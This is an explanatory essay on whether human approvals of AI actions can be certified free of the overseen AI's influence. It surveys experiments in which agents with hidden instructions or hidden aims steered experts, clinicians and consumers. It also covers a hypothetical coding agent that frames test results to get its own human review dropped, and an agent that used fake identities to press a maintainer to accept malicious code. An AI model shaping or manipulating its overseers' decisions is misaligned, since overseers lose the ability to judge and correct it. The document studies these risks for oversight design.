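# Certifying that human oversight decisions were made free of influence from the overseen AI

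## What is being certified, and why a signature does not show it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, with the aim of reducing the risks of using it for a particular task. Much of this work ends in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan that a model recommended, release a new model to customers, or let a program act without asking first. The person deciding often relies on material that the same AI system wrote, selected or shortened. Other people may then want to know whether an approval was really that person's own.

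Certification would be an outsider's answer to that question. Here, an overseer is a person with authority to approve, refuse or stop something an AI system does or asks permission to do. The overseen AI is the system whose action, output or release the overseer is deciding on. An approval is the overseer's recorded decision to let it go ahead. Influence is any effect the overseen AI's conduct has on what an overseer believes, wants or decides, and the term does not imply blame. A certifier is a third party who judges whether an approval was free of improper influence, meaning influence that undermines the approval.

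Suppose a software company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs and runs commands on its own. A human engineer currently reads every change before the agent can merge it into the code that customers run. The company is considering dropping this check and has left the decision to a board of five employees, at least three of whom must vote in favour. The agent tests a large batch of its own changes and writes a four-page summary of the results. The board members read the summary, ask the agent some questions and vote to drop the check. All five sign a form recording the result. Here the board members are the overseers, the agent is the overseen AI, and the recorded vote is the approval. The certifier has the form and needs to know what it proves.

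### How the agent reaches the board

The agent's influence begins before the board reads anything, because the agent chose which tests to run. If it never tested its changes to the payment code, no record of a payment failure exists, and a member who reads every log file will not find one. The agent then chose which results to include in the summary, perhaps forty out of several thousand, and how to word them. "Three failures, all on a server the company is retiring" and "three failures, cause unknown" could both be true of the same three events, but they would leave a reader feeling rather differently about the vote.

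The same thing happens in decision-support software generally, not only in coding agents. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection inside the EU's own institutions, such a system typically works out which data are relevant and draws a series of inferences from them before a person sees any output. The choice therefore reaches that person already framed.

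The agent can also try to persuade board members when they ask it questions, by tailoring each answer to the member who asked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test in which an agent applied cruder pressure, using fake online identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

The slowest form of influence builds up over months of ordinary work. Members who have used the agent since spring and seen it do well bring that trust to the vote. Some of it is based on good evidence, but they formed it while an engineer was reading every change, and they are now deciding about changes that nobody will read.

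Records reveal only some of these routes. A certifier who compares the summary with the logs can catch a misleading selection or slanted wording, and a transcript of the questions and answers will show the arguments. Neither the comparison nor the transcript will reveal a test the agent never ran, or how much benefit of the doubt a member had become used to giving it.

### Three things the form leaves open

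The form shows who decided and when, but not whether the agent influenced the decision, whether that influence was improper, or whether it changed the outcome. These questions can easily have different answers, though people tend to treat them as one.

The agent almost certainly had some influence here, since the board read its summary. A certificate denying any influence would almost never be true, and it would be odd to want one, because the agent may know more about its changes than anyone else does. Suppose the board was leaning three to two against the proposal, and the agent pointed out a genuine and relevant test result that everyone had missed. One member switched and the proposal passed. The agent changed the outcome, but most people would see nothing wrong with how it did so.

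Now suppose the agent left two failed runs out of its summary, and an engineer later traced both failures to a broken test server. The omission looks improper, but the board would have voted the same way with the two runs included. Or suppose the omission changed one member's vote but not the board's decision, so that the board approved by five to nothing instead of four to one. Whether either omission should invalidate the approval depends on which of several standards the certifier applies.

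Whether the outcome changed is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because the board voted only once. Answering it requires comparing that vote with how the same people, or people much like them, would have voted on a neutral file, one that presents the evidence without the agent's involvement and without arguing for either side.

Agreement between person and machine is a poor substitute for that comparison. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that began using a tool called HART in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias, the habit of accepting an output because a machine produced it. It may well be, but frequent agreement does not establish that, because officers who had never seen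 the score might have made nearly the same decisions.

### Influence, inattention and plain error

An approval can also be worth very little even when nothing has improperly influenced the person giving it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The website Hyrax, in its account of the same data, adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. The inference is plausible, but part of the gap must have other causes. Most commands are probably safe, as Anthropic itself says, and a user may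 reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one.

An inattentive overseer would have approved almost anything in the file, whereas an influenced overseer's vote depends on what the agent put there. A rough test for influence is therefore to vary the agent's account while holding the facts fixed and see whether the votes change. An overseer who reads a fair file carefully and draws the wrong conclusion has made a plain error, and would have made it even if the agent had written nothing.

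Approvals given through inattention or error, or by overseers who lack real power, could pass a test of freedom from improper influence and still be bad approvals. A certificate that did not make this clear would mislead its readers. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. It also recalls the advisory group that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, set up around its 2020 grading algorithm. The group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so nobody needed to sway its members.

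Fatigue is hard to classify. If the agent sends the board three hundred routine requests in a week and members have stopped reading them by Thursday, the agent's conduct has affected their decisions, which is influence under the definition above. If the company's own software generates the requests at fixed points, the fault lies with whoever designed the software. The certifier therefore has to find out who controlled the number and timing of the requests, which the signed form will not record.

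### What an approval is worth as evidence

For anyone who was not in the room, the approval is a piece of evidence about whether the proposal is safe, and one can put rough numbers on how good that evidence is. Suppose an informed outsider gives a proposal like this one an 80% chance of being safe before the vote. Suppose also that careful boards approve 90% of safe proposals and 20% of unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

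P(safe | approved) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.76 ≈ 95%.

Now let influence from the overseen AI raise the two approval rates to 95% and 70%:

P(safe | approved) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.76 / 0.90 ≈ 84%.

Out of a hundred such proposals, careful boards let through 4 unsafe ones and influenced boards let through 14. Influenced boards also approve slightly more of the safe proposals, but their approvals are weaker evidence of safety because the ratio of the approval rate for safe proposals to the rate for unsafe ones falls from 4.5 to about 1.4. If the agent had instead persuaded boards to approve 99% of safe proposals and 22% of unsafe ones, the ratio would still be 4.5 and an approval would be just as strong evidence as before. Influence therefore does not always weaken an approval as evidence, but it does when it gets unsafe proposals approved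 nearly as often as safe ones.

An outsider cannot tell from the approval rate whether the boards are influenced or careful. The influenced boards in this example approve 90% of all proposals, and careful boards would also approve 90% if every proposal they saw were safe.

Having five people vote does not help much either. If the same rates apply to each member and the members vote independently, a majority of careful members approves an unsafe proposal only about 6% of the time, and its approval raises the probability that a proposal is safe from 80% to nearly 99%. A majority of influenced members approves an unsafe proposal about 84% of the time, and its approval raises that probability only to about 83%, slightly less than approval by one influenced reviewer would. Majority voting filters out mistakes that each member is unlikely to make but amplifies those that each is likely to make.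 Real members who read the same summary and talk to each other do not vote independently, so the 99% is too optimistic.

These rates are invented, but measured ones can be worse. According to Hyrax, Anthropic had human testers review commands, and they caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same dangerous commands. Even if the testers had approved every safe command, their approval could have raised an 80% prior that a command was safe to no more than about 82%. They blocked roughly 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which lowers that maximum to about 81%. Approving commands one at a time is very different from reviewing a summary as a board member, and Anthropic published the comparison to support replacing the prompts with the classifier. The likely cause is also fatigue, which requires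 no persuasion by the AI. Still, the result gives some idea of how weak a recorded approval can be as evidence.

### What the law requires of the overseer

The main legal text on human oversight is the EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. It obliges providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to

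- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must also verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

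These duties concern how providers design a system and what its overseers can do. A company could meet all of them and a one-sided summary could still steer its board. People who know about automation bias can still be subject to it, and the power to override an output is of little use to someone the output has already convinced. Article 14 contains no test for whether a particular decision was the overseer's own.

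It also does not apply yet. The original date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days before that, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade body. The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A coding agent working on ordinary business software would probably fall outside that group.

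European data protection law has dealt with a related problem for longer. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and an organisation might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign. Under EU guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), organisations cannot avoid it "by fabricating human involvement". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) would go further where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding on its own and to arrange oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as a legal interpretation.

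British law has a gap here. Since February 2026, people subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means have had the right to learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Huq would fill part of the gap with the *Tameside* duty, from a 1970s court case, which requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides. For AI-assisted decisions, Huq argues, those steps should include checking that the system is suitable and reliable. The duty is light, because a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. It also binds public bodies but not company boards, and it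 concerns what the official found out, which is only part of what a certifier needs to know.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, contains the closest official statement of the standard a certifier would need. The committee wrote that the mere presence of a human in the loop is "not enough to constitute ...". It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations were addressed to the government, which had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, that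 deadline passed without any commitments.

### Whether anyone certifies this today

As of December 2026, no regulator, standards body or audit firm appears to certify that a human approval was free of influence from the AI system under review. Practitioners are still working out what evidence this would require. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, posted on a European Commission discussion forum in June, Phiri (2026) asked whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician had seen, which model version had produced the recommendation and whether intervention had been possible at that moment. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the time of the decision, so later paperwork cannot recover them. Another participant, Remy Wehrung, expected companies to hand the record-keeping to AI monitoring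 agents, in which case a certifier would have to examine a second AI system as well.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees a system and how. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is a sensible goal, but it differs from certifying that a decision was free of the AI's influence, since a board can reach its own view freely and still let a harmful change through. The forum proposals are closer to this kind of certification, because a certifier would need most of what they would record. But even a complete record of what the board saw would not show how much that material influenced anyone's vote.

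## How AI systems shape the people who review them

Experimenters can measure an adviser's influence by giving one group of reviewers an adviser that favours option A and a similar group one that favours option B, while keeping the facts the same. The difference between the two groups' choices is the adviser's effect. A single board vote does not allow this comparison. Much of what a certifier can know about influence comes from experiments of roughly this kind, most of them less than two years old.

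### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

The experiment closest to the board's situation comes from Anthropic. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with the company's agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

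Each participant played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advice service for farms, and the analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it. According to a report on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4% before it would extend the service. Four choices came up along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

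- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield for each unit of operating cost;
- compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels, or by difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time;
- assess the whole membership, or only the farms that enrolled;
- weight farms by how much they produce, or count each farm once.

A competent analyst could defend either side of each choice. For each participant, a coin flip decided which side the agent would favour on each choice, and a fifth flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. Participants did not know this. The trade site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to promote its side but stay honest, falsify no data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that side.

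On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If people follow the agent that often whichever option it favours, then 86% pick option A when the agent favours A and 14% pick A when it favours B. The difference of 72 percentage points is the effect Herdağdelen and colleagues report (p < .001).

Participants who did not care how to weight the farms and took whatever the agent offered probably explain some of the result, but not all of it. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. The researchers leave open whether these people were persuaded or just went along, which is hard to tell from their data.

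The size of the effect also depends partly on the kind of decision. The researchers picked choices with two defensible answers. An honest agent has much less room to sway people on whether a test passed or failed, so I don't think certifiers should expect a 72-point effect there.

### How small choices settled the large one

The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had a much weaker effect. It moved recommendations by 17 points (p = 0.069), and a gap at least this large would appear about 7 times in 100 if the opinion had no effect. Yet the coin flips on the four analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

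These results are consistent because the recommendation depended mainly on whether the estimated gain cleared the cooperative's threshold, and the estimate depended on the four choices. The agent had already helped to determine that estimate before participants made their recommendation, so its fifth opinion, on the recommendation itself, could make little difference. The agent was also instructed to respect clear data, so it could not argue very hard for extending a service whose estimated benefit was close to zero. Participants mostly seem to have followed their own estimates, as a good analyst should. The researchers also checked whether the agent could get people to recommend against their own estimates. It appeared to raise the rate of such recommendations by 23 points, but this could be chance (p = 0.110).

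Neither figure is precise. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% range of about zero to 35 points for the 17-point effect, so the direct effect may be negligible or fairly large. The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis with about three participants for each of the sixteen possible combinations of four coin flips.

The same thing could easily happen to the software company's board. Suppose it has agreed to drop the human check if fewer than 0.5% of the agent's changes cause a serious failure. Someone has to decide what counts as serious, whether to include servers that are about to retire, and whether to count failures per change or per customer affected. If the agent makes those choices, the rate could be 0.3% or 0.9% depending on what it chooses, and the members will vote according to whether the rate is below their threshold. A certifier who examined only what the agent said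 about the vote would find hardly any influence, because nearly all of it happened earlier, when the agent chose how to calculate the rate.

### What the analysts said afterwards

Most participants remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

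These numbers don't fully support KIberblick's headline, which says that the experts followed the agent without noticing. Someone who has to justify a statistical method will normally give reasons for it, and "the agent suggested it" is not much of a reason. An analyst who accepted a good argument from the agent may repeat it without hiding anything. So the 15% is weak evidence of what participants had noticed, but it is good evidence of what they would tell a certifier who asked. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

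Psychologists found much the same thing before chatbots existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the altered prices shifted their valuations as much as they shifted undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted that the price had affected them, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

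A board member's statement that "I reached my own view" is weak evidence that they did, since an influenced member would sincerely write the same sentence. A member's admission that they skimmed the summary and accepted whatever the agent recommended is more informative, because a certifier has no obvious reason to doubt it.

### Fewer mistakes, and a plan registered late

The trial also had a comparison group that worked without AI. According to 凤凰网, 55% of that group's analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

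Unlike the serious flaws, the four choices had no right answer, so an agent can prevent most of the mistakes and still decide the matters of judgment. This makes it hard to recommend that overseers work alone. Their approvals would be more independent, but if the board resembled these analysts, many more of those approvals would rest on a mistake.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the results, and registering late weakens that guarantee. This casts little doubt on the 72-point effect. It casts more on the 17-point result, though a team bending its plan would presumably have aimed for a p-value below the usual 0.05 cut-off. The fictional client and the single short session seem bigger limitations, because an analyst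 whose job depended on the answer might have argued back more.

The trial probably understates the problem in one respect. It randomly assigned participants to agents with different opinions, so the influence showed up as disagreement between participants. A deployed model is likely to favour the same side whoever is asking. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warned that teams using one model could reach a false consensus, which could make reviews of AI safety less independent. Five board members might vote unanimously only because they each consulted the same agent.

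### Advisers with a hidden aim

Anthropic's agent presented the evidence accurately, though it did not disclose the coin flip. Other researchers have studied advisers that try to steer people towards a bad choice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; final version published in PNAS on 14 September 2026) reports an experiment with 233 people. Each participant faced three scenarios about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had one best option and three inferior ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

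*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives the published results of an experiment in which participants had one of three AI advisers. The first was neutral. The second had a hidden aim, set by instructions that awarded it 100 points for landing the user on a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. The two steering advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8, a shift of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

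Most participants were content with the advice. For purchases, 86.8% called the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose adviser also used tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The tactics did not reliably increase the effect. In the preprint, however, 28.9% of participants in the purchase scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the adviser used tactics, compared with 13.2% when it only had the hidden aim. A certifier who searches a transcript for flattery or false urgency would therefore be looking for tactics that made less difference to the outcome than the hidden aim did.

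The scenarios were hypothetical and participants had no money at stake. The preprint is also inconsistent about how often neutral-adviser cases in the purchase scenarios ended in a switch to a harmful option, with 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results section. Either figure is high enough to matter, because it shows that people also change their minds for the worse after talking to a neutral adviser. A bad decision after a conversation with an AI system therefore does not by itself show that the system steered the person.

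Taken together with the Anthropic trial, these results suggest that whether advice is honest is a poor guide to whether it moves people. The percentages are not directly comparable, since the analysts chose between two reasonable options and Sabour's participants had a best option. But an agent that said nothing false moved experts on most of their analytical choices, and a certifier who checked only the accuracy of the agent's statements would have passed every one of those conversations.

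### How much expertise protects

An AI system has also led doctors to make choices that experts had agreed were harmful. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 neurocritical care physicians from 42 countries anonymised cases from their specialty. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one steering towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Across 2,485 decision points, physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the helpful instructions and 49% of the time with the harmful ones. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%.

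Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version of the AI, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about it. Two suspected systematic steering. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage. Comparing the two versions exaggerates how far the harmful one pulled doctors from their normal practice, because the other steered them towards the right answer and neither condition shows what they would have done alone. A ward would also offer some protection that the experiment lacked, such as colleagues and the chance to see a patient getting worse.

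According to 凤凰网, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial either. The trial had 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate protective effect. The Transmitter reports that when 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without automated detection, the six most skilled were worse at finding difficult cancers with it. More skilled readers seem to have been harmed more by the automated help, but six people is a very small group.

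Some evidence suggests that expertise does help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into pieces and scrutinised the agent's output, even though it meant finishing less. This may not contradict the other results, because knowledge helps people catch invalid work, whereas the cooperative's analysts were choosing between valid options. For the board, having an experienced engineer among the five is a reason to expect fewer missed technical errors, but only a weak reason to think that the agent did not sway the vote.

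### Persuasion, and opinions that shift by themselves

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants and published the study in Science on 4 December 2025. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk that month by AISI's Gausen (2025) covering nearly 100,000 participants, reported that frontier models had a persuasive effect of 12 to 16 percentage points and that AI systems beat humans at deception.

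Those effects are far smaller than 72 points, perhaps because people have often held their political opinions for years and know the arguments against them. Few people have a settled opinion on how to weight farms. A vote on dropping the human check probably falls between these cases, since engineers have views about code review but will not have seen these test results before.

AI can also shift opinions without arguing. In experiments with more than 2,500 people, autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of issues such as the death penalty or fracking. Participants' opinions moved towards that side without their noticing, and warning them in advance did not prevent the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, stresses that underlying attitudes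 changed as well as the text. If board members draft their written reasons with the help of the same AI model, it may partly shape both those reasons and the members' confidence in them.

Influence that accumulates over weeks is harder to study, because people's judgments also vary for other reasons. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas on two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. Each time, they rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. Unknown to them, the human-written idea was the same both times.

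Raters were only moderately consistent when scoring the unchanged idea, with a reliability score of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their rating exactly. An individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could confidently call it a real change of mind. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general rise. "Varies" would therefore be safer than "drifts" in the title.

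The study also cannot show that AI caused any of the change. Everyone rated AI-generated ideas, so there was no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues list exposure to those ideas as one possible cause, along with growing familiarity with the rating scales and new developments in the participants' fields. None of the factors they measured, such as the order of the ideas or the time between sessions, explained the variation.

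For a certifier, this study is mainly a warning about noise, because a single changed vote is weak evidence of influence. If a board member would approve a particular borderline file on 70% of days, two readings of it on different days would give different votes 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, with no influence from anyone. The repeated idea also offers a simple check for slow change. Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI system to the first set of ratings. Its newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea gained 0.44, so the higher scores were not good evidence of progress. Anyone comparing a board's approvals from before and after it began working with an agent would similarly need the members to judge an old case again.

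### Inattention leaves different traces

The permission prompts in Claude Code involve a different failure. For its experiment on dangerous commands, Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor to code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through the session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Most testers approved it even though the agent had made no case for it, so persuasion cannot explain the approvals.

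The testers responded little to what was on the screen, as one would expect of inattentive people. Approval was about 97% among ordinary users on ordinary prompts and about 86% among testers on a dangerous one, a drop of 11 points, though the comparison is rough because the groups differ. In the expert trial, by contrast, changing only which reasonable option the agent favoured moved decisions by 72 points.

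The same people can be inattentive in one setting and open to influence in another. Claude Code users often reject the agent's plans, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Board members will probably read a four-page summary before a vote, since it is more like a plan than a permission prompt. Reading it protects them against approving something blindly, but also fully exposes them to the agent's wording and its choice of what to include.

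### Advice that changes little, and evidence from real work

People do not always follow AI advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. The study included 572 people, some of whom served as the human advisers. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking with another person, and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, but the evidence that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice was weak, so a modest effect remains possible.

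Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, even though it seems to have had little effect. In Sabour's experiment, people also praised advisers that were steering them wrong. Satisfaction with an AI adviser is therefore a very poor measure of how much it influenced people.

The chatbot's lack of a fixed position may explain why so little changed. When the researchers asked the model directly how much to donate, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90, and it affirmed what the user was already doing in 87% of chats. Comparing averages will not detect influence from an agent that agrees with everyone, though such an agent could still make a board member more confident in a view that deserved more doubt.

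Experts sometimes trust AI too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' results on average, partly because they often overrode it when it was confident. A certifier who treated every disagreement with the AI as a sign of sound independent judgment would have rated those radiologists highly.

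Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments with invented tasks or no real consequences. Data from everyday use are scarcer and harder to interpret. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those where an automatic classifier reviewed the commands. The sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model did the grading. Users had also chosen their own settings, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each one. The software maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in the UK government test is a single case. No published study appears to have randomly varied the position an agent took before a real approval board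 and recorded how the members voted.

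## Choosing which influence spoils an approval

Almost no approval could meet a standard of no influence at all, as the board's case has shown. Meeting it would also be undesirable, because people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed, as Gaube and colleagues point out. If the board learned nothing from the agent's test results, it would avoid the agent's influence but know too little to be fit to vote.

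In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Software that picks the order of a student's maths exercises is useful only because it changes what the student believes, and people can knowingly ask for that kind of influence.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically modelled a person whose preferences and beliefs an AI system can change. One of the eight objectives they compared requires those preferences and beliefs to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the system could comply only by doing nothing. An agent under this rule could not even tell the board about a failed test. The other seven objectives either encouraged influence that people would not want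 or ruled out too much, so a certifier should expect any standard to misjudge some cases.

### Four workable standards

Four less strict standards look workable, but they require a certifier to prove quite different things:

- The approval stands if the agent did not manipulate anyone. The certifier has to establish how the agent behaved and, on most definitions, what it was aiming at and whether the members noticed.
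- The approval stands if the agent did not change the outcome. The certifier has to show that the board would also have approved on some specified alternative to the agent's account.
- The approval stands if no influence came by a forbidden route. Someone lists in advance how the agent may affect a vote, such as by supplying test results, and how it may not, such as by flattering the members or wearing them out. The certifier has to show that nothing forbidden moved the vote.
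- The approval stands if the conditions were sound. The certifier has to show that the board followed rules designed to keep improper influence out. A serious breach spoils the approval even if it changed no votes, which is roughly how American labour law treats union elections.

A legal rule can combine several of these. The EU AI Act, for example, bans some manipulative AI systems. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a banned system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause a decision they would not otherwise have made. Significant harm must be at least reasonably likely, and all the conditions must be met, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a guide by the law firm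 Arthur Cox.

This would make a very weak certificate, though it may be sensible for a ban, where doubt should favour the accused. If an approval failed only when someone had proved manipulation, a changed outcome and likely harm, almost every approval would pass, including many that nobody had looked at closely.

### What counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. It works because the target does not understand what is influencing them. Persuasion, by contrast, appeals openly to a person's ability to choose. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim knows it.

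Their examples show that hidden influence can be manipulative even when it is accurate and has a good result. If your friends parade fine martinis in front of you when you ought not to drink, they tempt you but don't manipulate you, because you know what they are doing. Suppose other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that you will see them, and you decide to stay sober. They have manipulated you, even though the articles are accurate and you agree that you made the better choice. By the same reasoning, an agent could manipulate the board with a summary containing nothing false.

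It is not obvious how much of an influence must be hidden for it to count as hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it is enough that people can roughly guess why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking. Board members therefore need to know roughly what the agent's summary is for, but not how a language model chooses its words.

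Some philosophers think that manipulation can also be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues disagree, and recent research on AI often agrees with them. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Autonomy and online manipulation* raises a more difficult objection for a certifier, arguing that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. Whether manipulation reduces autonomy would then be a separate, empirical question, and finding manipulation would not settle whether the approval was still the board's own.

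A certifier also has to choose between judging attempts to influence and judging their results. Someone can lie without being believed, but they deceive someone only if that person forms a false belief. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation, like deception, requires an effect on the target. Because such effects are hard to establish, they focus on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A certifier would probably have to do the same.

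### Which marks of manipulation a certifier can observe

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A certifier could find some evidence on each, but rarely enough to reach a conclusion.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. The developer's records may show this, for example if the agent earned more reward whenever a reviewer accepted its changes. An incentive does not prove that the agent acted on it, and an agent without one could still have learned flattery by imitating human writing.

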